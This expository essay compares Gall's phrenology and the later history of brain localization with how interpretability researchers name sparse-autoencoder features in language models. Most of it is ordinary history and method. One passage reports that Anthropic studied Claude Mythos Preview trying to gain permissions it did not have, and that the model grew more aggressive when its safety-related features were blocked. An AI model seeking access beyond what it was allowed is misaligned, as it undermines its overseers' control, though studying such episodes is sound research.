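# Faculty psychology, phrenology and brain localization as a warning for naming features in language models

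## What is compared: faculties in a brain and labelled features in a language model

Faculty psychology explains mental life by a list of distinct powers, or faculties, such as memory, judgment and courage, each named for what it does. Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) drew up his own list, assigned each faculty an organ in the brain, and claimed that the shape of the skull shows the size of each organ. This doctrine, called phrenology, failed, but the broader idea of localization, that particular mental functions depend on particular parts of the brain, survived. Neuroscientists have been revising the functions, the parts and the match between them ever since. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, now give everyday names to parts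 of these models, and some critics think that this repeats the old mistake.

York University's *The 27 faculties of Franz Joseph Gall* lists courage fourth, in one entry with self-defence and the tendency to get into fights. Gall claimed to find the organ for this faculty by looking at heads. According to *An Account of Dr. Gall's System of Craniology*, which a London medical journal printed in March 1806, he toured the prison at Torgau in Saxony in the summer of 1805 and stopped at a man who had belonged to a gang of robbers. Gall saw in him a marked instinct for fighting and remarked that he "might have been a good soldier", so the same label could fit a robber or a soldier.

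The modern example is a feature labelled "God". A feature here is a pattern of activity inside a model. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers found this one around 2023 in a deliberately simple model with 512 artificial neurons. On closer study, such features seemed less specific than their labels. A "God" feature might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no evident connection to the label.

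Phrenologists and researchers who label features both pick out a part of a complicated system, observe that it is associated with certain cases (the heads of fighters, passages about God) and name it with an ordinary word from their own vocabulary. People then reason from that word. A phrenologist who felt the same bump on a new head inferred courage, and a researcher who sees the same feature active on a new text may infer that the model is processing the idea of God.

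Gall measured the outside of the head and compared one person with another, whereas an interpretability researcher measures the model's internal activity exactly, on as many inputs as they have time for. Gall also started with a trait and then looked for its organ. The historian Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, describes him seeking out people with some striking talent or propensity and then studying the shape of their heads. With features, an algorithm usually finds the parts first and somebody names them later.

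### From neurons to dictionary features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a series of layers, which each compute new numbers from the old ones. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. A neuron is one position in the list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word only for positions in one part of each layer, and count a neuron as active on an input when its number is positive.

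Early interpretability researchers looked for neurons with one meaning each. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this hope to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the working unit of the nervous system. But the researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron is active on several unrelated kinds of input. Neuroscientists had reported something similar in animal brains.

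The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 is ambiguous on its own because it is active for both cats and chairs, but each pair has a single meaning. A thousand neurons form 499,500 different pairs, so pairs can represent far more concepts than single neurons can. Concepts interfere when too many are present at once, however, so the scheme works only if each concept is rare, or *sparse*, in the text.

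A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It takes the activations as input, rewrites them as a much longer list made up mostly of zeros, and then has to rebuild the original activations from that longer list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, which with the usual choice of function is

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

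$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $h$ the longer list, and $\hat{x}$ (written x_hat in plain text) the reconstruction. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one entry in a learned dictionary: a direction in the model's activity. Such an entry is a dictionary feature, and the matching number in $h$ is its strength on the present input. Training makes the following loss as small as possible over a great many activations:

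$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths in $h$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the network could use hundreds of entries for every token, but a very large penalty would push every entry to zero and the network would fail to reconstruct $x$.

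As a worked example, suppose the dictionary for the three neurons above has four entries: cat (1, 1, 0), chair (1, 0, 1), bread (0, 1, 1) and rain (1, 1, 1). Rain is included so that there are more concepts than neurons. The following encoder, with $b_{dec}$ at zero, separates the four concepts.

| Entry | Weights on neurons 1, 2, 3 | Offset | Strength when x = (0.9, 1.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0 | 1 |
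| chair | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0 | −0.65, so 0 |
| bread | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | −0.35, so 0 |
| rain | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 0 |

Only "cat" is active, and the reconstruction is (1, 1, 0). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 and the loss is 0.12. If the input contains both a cat and a chair, x = (2, 1, 1). The strengths are then 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for chair and 2 for rain, which is absent. The reconstruction is (3, 2.5, 2.5), and the squared error is 5.5. Real models have thousands of neurons, so their directions can overlap far less than these do, and several features can be active together without this interference.

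The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, without reference to cats, God or any other concept. Researchers hope that parts which do this well will also be ones that a person can understand. In 2023, groups led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Hoagy Cunningham published the papers that made the method popular, using small models. Others have since scaled it up, in one case to a dictionary of 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4. The early enthusiasm has faded, partly because of doubts about whether dictionary features are real units of the model, but developers still use the method. In 2026 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to examine episodes in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to gain permissions that it did not have.

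### How a feature gets its label

The features in a trained dictionary have no names. To label them, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record each feature's strength on every token. For each feature, they keep the passages where it was strongest. A person, or more often another language model, then reads these passages and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf, the passages mention someone's strongest childhood memories, a deep appreciation for the power of science and the most rewarding aspects of a career, and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions". Other labels in their survey include "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s".

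In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this procedure to have GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of an earlier model, GPT-2 XL. Later researchers applied it to dictionary features. The explanations can depend heavily on the choice of text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the top passages.

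A fluent label may still be wrong, so researchers score it, usually by testing how well it predicts the feature's activity. In the version that Bills and colleagues introduced, a second language model receives the label and a new text, without the feature's activity, and guesses how strongly the feature responds to each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths. Most of the first labels scored poorly, with only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reaching 0.8. Those labels described neurons, whose mixed meanings had prompted researchers to look for better units.

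Cheaper tests ask for a yes or no. In detection, the scoring model judges whether a whole passage would activate the feature; in fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a compact rule of the first kind. A judge compares the label with four passages on which the feature was active and four on which it was not. If the label matches a share $r^+$ of the active passages and correctly rejects a share $r^-$ of the others, the score is

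$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A label that fits all four active passages and correctly excludes two of the four inactive ones scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The label "text" scores zero because it fits every passage, including the inactive ones. Some teams ask a model to judge features directly instead of testing predictions. For *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o read the top passages for 100 randomly chosen features per method and gave each feature a description, a type of trigger and a grade. The researchers then compared its annotations with those of people. They sampled only features that had already passed a filter, so the average grade describes the better features rather than the whole dictionary.

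Prediction scores can mislead because of how the test examples are prepared. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the small model GPT-2. The software had cropped 91.3% of the activating examples so that the feature's strongest token was in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that did have the label reached 0.838. They may not have used the shortcut, since they did worse than the rule, but a test that can be passed without the label is weak evidence for any label. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score a label-free rule gets on the same items. This is a null baseline, a run of the test without the thing being tested, which shows what the method returns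 by itself.

### Four claims that a label can make

Suppose this process gives a feature the label "God" and a legitimately high score. Readers may take the label as any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

*The response claim* is that the unit responds to inputs of a certain kind. For example, a feature is active on passages about God and inactive on others. Gall's equivalent claim is that fighters have a prominence at a certain place on the head and peaceable people lack it. Prediction scores give evidence about the response claim, but testing only the passages that activate the feature most strongly is not enough, because this leaves out passages that activate it moderately and related passages that do not activate it. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore has a language model write two sets of prompts for each label, one that should activate the feature and one that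 is close in meaning but should not. For "God", the second set might include a guidebook entry on a cathedral.

It is harder to notice when a feature fails to activate where it should than when it activates where it shouldn't. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but doesn't activate in some arbitrary cases, where a different feature activates instead. A feature for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because the dictionary has a separate feature for elephants. Each feature looks clean on its own, so testing them one by one misses these exceptions.

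*The representation claim* is that the unit stands for the concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers often conflate two senses of "feature": the internal item that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, and what the information is about, which they call the content. A direction in activation space is a vehicle, and its content might be God or the Golden Gate Bridge. Correlation does not determine which content a vehicle has. A feature that is active on sermons could stand for God, a solemn style, or a handful of words that preachers favour, and in ordinary text the passages that activate it most strongly would be much the same in all three cases. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers need inputs that have one of these properties without the others, such as a flippant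 joke about God or a solemn speech about tax.

*The use claim* is that the model uses the unit for that concept, so that later steps depend on it in the way the label suggests. Gall similarly claimed that the organ produces the courage. Researchers can test this claim in a model by steering (adding a direction to the activity or strengthening it) or by ablation (silencing it), and then watching the output. Williams and colleagues hold that representing something already involves being of use to the system, so for them this claim is close to the previous one. The two should still be kept separate, because people can be right about what a feature stands for and wrong about what it does. In the study of Claude Mythos Preview, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, Anthropic's researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active while the model was misbehaving. When they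 blocked these features, the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using them to hold back from risky steps, a role that could not be seen from the labels, though these were accurate enough about the inputs.

*The category claim*, the most ambitious, is that the concept is one of the categories into which the model itself sorts things to do its task. Gall made the corresponding claim about the mind when he grouped self-defence, courage and quarrelsomeness as one fundamental power. Successful steering is not enough to establish the category claim, because the researcher chose the topic. A researcher can collect texts about almost any topic, average the activations to get a direction, and may well influence the output by adding that direction.

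A model's own categories may also have no everyday name. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might solve such sums with simple carries, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only afterwards. Anyone who searched the network for a "carry the one" feature would have been applying their own category to it.

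Researchers disagree about whether a model has a single correct set of categories. Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues reply that complex systems rarely have one natural division, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for the purpose at hand. If they are right, researchers can't test a proposed category until they say what it is for. For example, "God" might be a good category for predicting how a model will continue a sermon but a poor one for explaining why it refuses a request.

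## Faculty psychology and phrenology, and how their claims were revised

Long before Gall, philosophers had divided the mind into powers, or faculties, and others had assigned these to places in the head. Medieval scholars usually put sensation and imagination in the front ventricles of the brain (its fluid-filled spaces), reason in the middle and memory at the back. Young notes that they chose these locations by speculation. Later writers moved the faculties from the ventricles to the solid parts of the brain without questioning the list of faculties itself.

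### Naming a power and explaining it

Faculty psychology became a systematic doctrine in the eighteenth century. The German philosopher Christian Wolff (1679–1754) divided the mind into a power of knowing and a power of desiring, each with a lower and a higher part. Sense, imagination and memory belonged to the lower part of knowing, and understanding and reason to the higher. Wolff thought all of these came from a single power of the soul to represent the world, so he was less committed to separate parts than his lists suggest. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) distinguished intellectual powers, such as perception, memory and judgment, from active powers, such as appetite, affection and will. He thought the step from an activity to a power hardly needed defending, because "Every operation supposes a power in the being that operates" (quoted in Young). On this view, if people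 remember things, they must have a power of remembering.

This is hard to deny, but it adds very little. John Locke had made the same complaint almost a century before Reid, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), book II, chapter 21. Locke accepts that people have the power to think and to choose, but he objects to treating the understanding and the will as agents that do the thinking and choosing. If we talk that way, he argues, we might as well suppose a speaking faculty, a walking faculty and a dancing faculty. Someone who is told that the digestive faculty digests our food has learned nothing about digestion.

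The best-known version of this objection is a joke at the end of Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). A candidate for a medical degree is asked why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. His answer is true and somewhat informative, since it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to, say, the wine the patient drank with it. But it doesn't explain how opium causes sleep or what else the drug might do. Critics now raise the same objection to feature labels.

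The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart (1776–1841) argued that psychologists had grouped similar mental events under a class name such as "memory" and then mistaken the class for a force that produces the events. He proposed instead that the basic items were individual ideas, which strengthen or suppress one another according to mathematical laws, and that remembering was one result. Few psychologists now accept those laws, but they at least had consequences beyond the facts Herbart started from. A faculty can explain something only if it also has consequences beyond the facts it was based on. Gall's faculties did, because he claimed that each had an organ of a certain size at a certain place.

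### How Gall found his organs

Gall thought the philosophers' faculties were too general. Everyone has memory, judgment and will, so these can't explain why one person becomes a musician and another a thief. Gall compared the philosophers to a naturalist who knows only that all bodies have weight and extension, and so can't tell gold from copper. He wanted faculties that vary between people and between species, and he looked for them in families, schools, prisons and asylums, and in the biographies of remarkable people. Young considers this an important advance, because earlier psychologists had mostly asked how a mind comes to know objects, whereas Gall asked how people and animals live.

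Gall's method grew out of an observation he made at school, where the classmates who memorized more easily than he did had large, prominent eyes. He noticed the same thing at university. He reasoned that if memory had an outward sign, other talents might too. As a medical student he connected these signs with the brain. According to W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, a textbook account, he concluded that people with good verbal memories had a large organ for this ability in the frontal lobes, directly behind the eyes, and that it pushed the eyes forward.

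Young sets out the general inference as a chain in *The Functions of the Brain* (1968). A striking talent or propensity implies a strong innate faculty, which implies a large organ in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), which implies a prominence on the skull. Gall thought that the organ caused both the behaviour and the prominence. He could observe only the behaviour and the skull, and he inferred the faculty and the organ.

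Phrenologists looked for prominences shared by people with a striking trait, and also for flat regions on the heads of people they thought lacked it. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) reports that phrenologists searched for the organ of combativeness by looking for flat regions on the heads of "Hindoos and Ceylonese", whom they considered peaceable. For the organ of sexual feeling, they felt the heads of "emotional" young women and of recent widows. In both cases they used a stereotype about who had the trait to decide which heads counted as evidence.

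Gall relied surprisingly little on evidence from the brain itself. He was lecturing on its functions by 1796, but Johann Gaspar Spurzheim, who became his pupil in 1800, recalled that Gall had not yet begun to examine its structure by then. Gall accepted a brain injury as further proof of an organ only after he had found the organ by other means. Young describes Gall's evidence on verbal memory, including the case of a young man who could no longer recall names after a fencing foil entered near his nostril and reached his brain. Gall gave this case no more weight than that of a patient who pointed to the lower part of his forehead when he couldn't find his words.

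Phrenologists rarely treated a head that did not fit as evidence against their claims about an organ. Gall held only that the shape of the head represents the shape of the brain "in most cases", and phrenologists held that the size of an organ shows its strength only if other things are equal. Suppose a gentle man's skull suggested a large organ of combativeness. A phrenologist could reply that his skull was unrepresentative, or that a large organ of cautiousness was restraining him. Either reply might be true, but phrenologists had no independent way to check. Young concludes that Gall's method let him form a hypothesis and find support for it, but not refute it.

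Gall's 27 faculties included the impulse to propagation, love of offspring, larceny (combined with the sense of property), musical talent and the sense of God and religion. Spurzheim parted from him in 1813 and expanded the list to 33 faculties, and later to 35, with additions such as hope and order. He divided the faculties into feelings and intellectual powers and gave many of them one-word names. He also removed the vices. He renamed Gall's organ of murder "Destructiveness", which he considered useful in moderation, and attributed crimes to its abuse. Later phrenologists listed more than 40 faculties. Their method set no limit on the number, since they could always notice another trait and another bump, and no test could show that two faculties were the same.

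### From skulls to brains

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens (1794–1867) began reporting experiments on living animals in 1822. His main method was ablation, which here meant cutting out part of the brain. Gall had objected to such experiments because an animal that is bleeding to death reveals little about normal behaviour. According to Young, Flourens dealt with this by limiting the bleeding, exposing only the part he wanted to remove, and keeping animals alive until they had recovered from the operation.

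In one experiment, Flourens removed a hen's cerebral lobes, the large upper part of the brain. Five months later, she wouldn't eat even when he had starved her for three days and put her beak into grain. She swallowed food placed in her beak, but swallowed sand just as readily. She also walked into obstacles. Flourens concluded that the cerebral lobes are the seat of perception, memory, judgment and will. In other experiments, he found that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, coordinates movement, and that a region of the brain stem controls breathing. The cerebellum finding contradicted Gall, who had put the sexual instinct there, and gave localization its first experimental support.

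However, Flourens found no separation of functions within the cerebral lobes. As he cut them away slice by slice, his animals lost all their faculties together, and if he left enough tissue, all the faculties returned. He concluded that the lobes act as a whole. Gall replied that each slice had cut through every organ at once, and Young agrees that the experiment could not have detected separate organs even if they existed. Flourens also worked mainly with birds and readily extended his conclusions to people.

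Flourens was a better surgeon than psychologist. He took perception, memory, judgment and will from tradition and never tested whether these were the right categories. In *Phrenology Examined* (1842), he reduced Gall's doctrine to two propositions: that the understanding resides only in the brain, which he thought true but not new, and that each faculty has its own organ, which he thought new but probably false. He also repeated the old objection to faculties, telling Gall that "your faculty is only a word". His own explanation that the hen ignored the grain because she had lost her judgment is open to the same objection. Flourens dedicated the book to Descartes, who held that the mind was indivisible, and Young argues that this commitment shaped how Flourens read his experiments. His view of the cerebral lobes nevertheless dominated research for almost half a century.

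#### Broca's patient

Some physicians in Paris continued to defend localization. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, who had trained partly under Gall, argued from 1825 that loss of speech results from damage to the frontal lobes. He relied on autopsies instead of skulls, and later offered 500 francs to anyone who could show him a case of severe frontal lobe damage without disturbed speech. In April 1861 his son-in-law, Ernest Auburtin, described a living patient who had lost his speech and promised to abandon the doctrine if an eventual autopsy did not find damage mainly in the frontal lobes.

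A few days later the surgeon Paul Broca found another suitable patient, Leborgne, among those in his care. Leborgne had lost his speech 21 years earlier, and people called him "Tan" after the syllable he usually produced. He soon died, and Broca found extensive damage to the left side of his brain. The damage was worst in the third frontal convolution, a fold in the lower part of the frontal lobe.

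Broca was much more careful than Gall about which function had been lost. Gall's faculty of verbal memory covered learning lessons by heart, reading, meticulous study and even the desire to make collections. Broca distinguished the general faculty of language, which connects ideas with signs of any kind, from the faculty of "articulated language", which coordinates the movements of speech. Patients who had lost their speech in this way understood what people said, could move their tongues and lips freely and, if they knew how to write, could put their thoughts on paper. They had therefore kept the general faculty of language and the use of their muscles, and had lost the more specific faculty of articulated language.

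Broca thought this kind of analysis had to come before any search for organs, and that its poor state was the main obstacle to progress. Gall had worked in the opposite order, from organ to faculty, at least in the case of courage. He opens his chapter on courage in *Organologie* by remarking that the organ behind a certain way of acting is sometimes much easier to discover than the faculty.

The damage also lay well behind the place above the eye sockets where phrenologists had put language. Broca called this difference "incompatible with the system of bumps" (quoted in Young). Leborgne's case was weak evidence for a precise location, though. He had had epilepsy since his youth and a paralysis that spread over many years, and no part of his left hemisphere was fully intact. Broca also inferred where the damage had begun without cutting the brain into sections. A second patient in the same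 year had more limited damage in the same region and no other symptoms. By 1863 Broca and his colleagues had collected twenty cases, all with damage on the left side and nineteen with damage in the third frontal convolution. Even so, Broca reserved judgment on the exact location when a serious exception came up.

#### Electrical stimulation

Broca was inclined to think that the lost faculty was intellectual rather than motor, partly because he accepted Flourens's view that the convolutions do not produce movement. In 1870 two German physicians, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig, showed that Flourens was wrong. They applied electric current to the exposed cortex of dogs and found five small areas where it consistently made particular muscles contract. One area moved the neck, two moved the foreleg in different ways, one moved the hind leg and one moved the face.

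The Italian anatomist Luigi Rolando had earlier produced movements by stimulating a pig's brain, and Flourens had replied that the current must have spread to deeper structures. Spreading current is a problem for such experiments, but it doesn't easily explain why stimulating neighbouring areas reliably moves different muscles. Young reports that Fritsch and Hitzig thought nobody had found these areas before because researchers who believed that the whole cortex did the same thing had seen no need to stimulate every part of it.

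The Scottish neurologist David Ferrier soon extended the method to other animals, including monkeys. He identified fifteen motor centres, and then areas for each of the five senses. Stimulating one point in a cat's brain slowly bent its left forepaw and raised its left shoulder. Ferrier compared some of the monkeys' movements to walking or swimming. His interpretations became bolder, moving from muscle contractions to purposeful actions and then to the mental functions behind them. He hoped to find the centres of "various mental endowments", and called this psychological reading of his results "scientific phrenology".

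Ferrier also reinterpreted Broca's discovery. He argued that the damaged region controls the movements of articulation, which kept Broca's location but changed its function from intellectual to motor. The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, whose ideas Ferrier had set out to test, warned in 1874 that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. A region may be necessary for speaking because it performs one step of the process, or because it connects regions that perform other steps.

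#### Lashley's rats

All these researchers were more precise about the brain than about behaviour. Flourens removed an exactly chosen part of a hen's brain and then simply watched what she did. Young dates standard quantitative tests of animal behaviour to 1898, and says the American psychologists Shepherd Franz and Karl Lashley combined such tests with brain surgery in the following decades.

The best-known results came from Lashley's *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed different amounts of cortex from different places, and counted their errors before and after. The number of errors depended mainly on how much cortex he removed and very little on where he removed it, a relationship he called mass action. He also proposed equipotentiality, the idea that any intact part of an area can carry out the functions of the whole. Cuts that separated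 parts of the cortex did little harm, so the memory of a maze did not seem to be a chain of connections between fixed points.

This was much stronger evidence than Flourens's slices, because Lashley varied the place and the amount of damage separately. In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter objected that running a maze may not be a single function, since a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If each of these depended on its own area, a larger injury would usually destroy more of these areas, and errors would increase with the size of the injury even though every component was localized. In reply, Lashley later showed that removing the visual cortex of rats that were already blind still damaged their memory of the maze, so the area must contribute something besides sight.

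Lashley's evidence counted against the idea that a complicated ability, such as learning a maze, has its own small, separate area of the brain. He never denied that particular areas are needed for movement or for seeing patterns. His experiments did not refute Gall's general idea that different parts of the brain do different things, and later researchers have found even more specialized regions, including some that respond mainly to faces.

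### Gall's three errors

Gall was wrong about what to measure, how to treat counter-examples and which mental categories to look for. Later writers who compare something to phrenology often treat these as a single error, but a researcher can correct one and still make the others.

#### The measure

Gall used the skull as evidence about the brain. Broca and later experimenters corrected this by examining or stimulating the brain directly. Nobody tested the skull evidence on a large scale until 2018, when Parker Jones and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. From each scan they extracted the outer surface of the head and measured its curvature at 40,962 points, then smoothed the measurements over a distance of about half a fingertip's width.

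UK Biobank had not asked its participants about Gall's faculties, so the researchers looked for substitutes among its questionnaires and cognitive tests. They found substitutes for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties and admit that they chose them partly in fun. They then dropped 12 of the 23, including courage, because too few participants were in the relevant groups.

| Gall's faculty | Later name | Substitute in the 2018 test | In the final analysis? |
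|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse to propagation | Amativeness | Lifetime number of sexual partners | Yes |
| Valour, self-defence | Combativeness | Working as a lawyer or judge | No |
| Murder, carnivorousness | Destructiveness | How often the person eats beef | Yes |
| Larceny, sense of property | Acquisitiveness | Number of vehicles in the household | Yes |
| Verbal memory | Words | Words beginning with "s" produced in one minute | Yes |
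| Musical talent | Tune | Working in music | No |

At each point on the head, the researchers tested whether curvature was associated with the substitute for each faculty, after allowing for age and sex. The usual 5% threshold would have produced about 2,000 false positives per faculty, so they used a stricter one that accounted for the number of tests. They found no significant association between any faculty and any part of the head.

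This result depends on how good the substitutes are, and eating beef is a poor measure of a tendency to murder. In a second test, which didn't use the substitutes, Parker Jones and colleagues compared the curvature of the scalp with the folding of the cortex underneath and found almost no relation. They report that the largest share of variance explained was 0.025%, but they also report that 97.5% was unexplained, which would make the explained share 2.5%. Either figure is far too small for anyone to read the brain from the scalp. Gall could have replied that he was concerned with the size of particular organs, while the researchers measured how much folded surface fits into a small volume.

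#### The counter-examples

Gall explained away exceptions by attributing them to the influence of other organs. He could have kept doing this even with a modern scanner that measured every organ exactly. To correct the habit, he needed to decide in advance which results would count against him.

Auburtin's promise was a rule of this kind. If patients could still speak despite damaged frontal lobes, he could answer that the damage might have missed the part that mattered. This resembles the phrenologists' excuses, but Auburtin also specified cases he could not explain away, such as a patient who had lost only speech and whose frontal lobes were intact. Young reports that Ferrier later adopted a similar principle. Ferrier thought that damage that happened to accompany a symptom could support almost any doctrine, so he valued clinical cases mainly for their negative results. If an area was completely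 destroyed and the function remained, the function could not depend on that area.

Statistical thresholds also help guard against false findings. Without the correction for multiple tests, Parker Jones and colleagues' map for the number of sexual partners has a patch at the front of the head, which they jokingly label the "frontal horn". Phrenologists had put the corresponding organ at the back. Someone free to choose the threshold and location after seeing the map could have reported a discovery.

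#### The categories

The third error is the hardest to correct, because better evidence about the brain may not reveal it. Gall assumed that the traits people notice in one another, such as courage or love of offspring, are the basic units of the mind and that each has its own organ. But a man might get into fights because he is fearless, easily frightened or prone to misreading other people's intentions. "Courage" could therefore describe his behaviour well without corresponding to any single process in his brain.

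Ferrier avoided Gall's other two errors but still had trouble with this one. He replaced the traits with sensations, movements and the associations between them. These categories fitted his experiments well, but Young considers him as naive as Gall for supposing that they could explain the rest of mental life in any simple way. Ferrier could show which area moved a monkey's arm, but he had little to say about why one monkey attacks and another retreats, the kind of question Gall had started with. As late as 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington wrote that the categories needed to connect the brain with behaviour had no names.

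Young points out that modern researchers have tried to localize most of the faculties on Gall's list, including sexual behaviour, maternal behaviour, self-defence and musical ability. But they mean such different things by these words from what Gall meant that, in his view, a list of the matches would amount to "an elaborate pun". The 2018 scans can't show whether Gall's categories were wrong, because if skull shape is unrelated to the brain's faculties, good and bad categories would give the same null result.

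## Brain imaging: the case for specialised regions and the problem of reading function from activity

Broca had to wait for his patient to die before he could examine the brain. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been able to use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to follow activity throughout a healthy volunteer's brain. The scanner measures the activity of nerve cells indirectly, through the oxygen in the blood, which rises in a patch of brain a few seconds after the cells there become more active. The image consists of blocks called voxels, often about three millimetres wide, each covering hundreds of thousands of cells.

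### From a contrast to a coloured blob

Someone looking at a photograph of a face in a scanner is also hearing the machine and trying to keep still, so much of the brain is active. To pick out the activity related to faces, researchers use a contrast, subtracting the activity in one condition from the activity in another. A volunteer might see faces for half a minute, then household objects, then faces again. For each voxel, software estimates the average response to faces and to objects, and colours the voxel if the difference is large enough relative to the random variation in the measurements.

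Suppose one voxel's signal rises 2% above its resting level for faces and 1% for objects, while another's rises 3% for both. Only the first can be coloured on a map of the difference, although the second is more active. A red spot on a grey brain therefore marks a reliable difference between two conditions, and the grey parts may have been just as active. Because researchers test tens of thousands of voxels, they also need a correction for multiple tests, like the one in the 2018 study of phrenology. Without one, Craig Bennett and colleagues found "active" voxels in a dead salmon.

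The subtraction rests on an assumption that goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders. In 1868 he estimated how long a mental step takes by timing people on a task with the step and a task without it, then subtracting one time from the other. This works only if adding the step leaves all the others unchanged. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion, and it is often doubtful. For example, a researcher hoping to isolate the search for a word might take the brain activity recorded while people name pictures and subtract the activity recorded while they only look at them. But people who have to name a picture may also look at it more closely, and the extra visual activity would then appear on the map as part of finding words.

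The result also depends on what the researcher subtracts. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, showed volunteers faces among either common objects or "nonobjects", images of no real thing. Faces shown among nonobjects activated parts of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain, on both sides. Faces shown among objects activated only a small region on the right. Flowers also activated both sides when shown among nonobjects, but neither side when shown among objects. If the researchers had compared flowers only with nonobjects, they could have concluded that the brain has an area specialised for flowers.

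### The fusiform face area

The best-known specialized region in the imaging literature comes from a contrast of this kind. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces than for objects.

The researchers then marked out this area separately in each person and measured its response to new images. In five people it responded more strongly to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions of the same pictures, and more strongly to faces than to houses. In another five it responded more strongly to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, even when the volunteers had to watch for repeated images, which made them attend closely to both. These tests addressed the rival explanations that the area responds to whatever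 people attend to, to any part of a human body, or whenever people have to tell similar things apart.

Researchers now call the scan that finds the area a localizer. It takes only a few minutes, and it is necessary because the area lies in a slightly different place in each brain, so averaging many brains would blur it. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, considers this method more influential than the original findings. Unlike Gall's method, it also allows a claim to be proved wrong, because researchers locate an area with one set of images and test the claim with another, and the claim could fail any new test.

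The face area has passed many such tests. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, report that it responds to photographs, line drawings and cat faces, which have few simple visual features in common. It responds almost twice as strongly to an upright two-tone face as to the same picture upside down, in which people have trouble seeing a face. When researchers show a face to one eye and something else to the other, people's perception switches between the two images, and the area is more active while they see the face. In another experiment, Yovel and Kanwisher made pairs of houses that differed in the spacing of their windows and doors, and pairs of faces that differed in the spacing of the eyes and mouth. They adjusted the images until people found the houses as hard to tell apart as the faces. The area still responded about three times as strongly to the faces as to the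 houses.

Responses alone cannot show that people need the area to see faces, but electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues studied a man who had electrodes on the surface of his brain to help doctors find the source of his epilepsy. When they passed current through two electrodes over face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus, he saw the faces of people in the room distort and seem to turn into other faces. Objects looked the same. Sham stimulation, in which the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, had no effect, and neither did stimulation through a pair of electrodes over nearby tissue that was not face-selective. He could still name pictures of famous people during stimulation, so it changed how faces looked without causing a general loss of face recognition.

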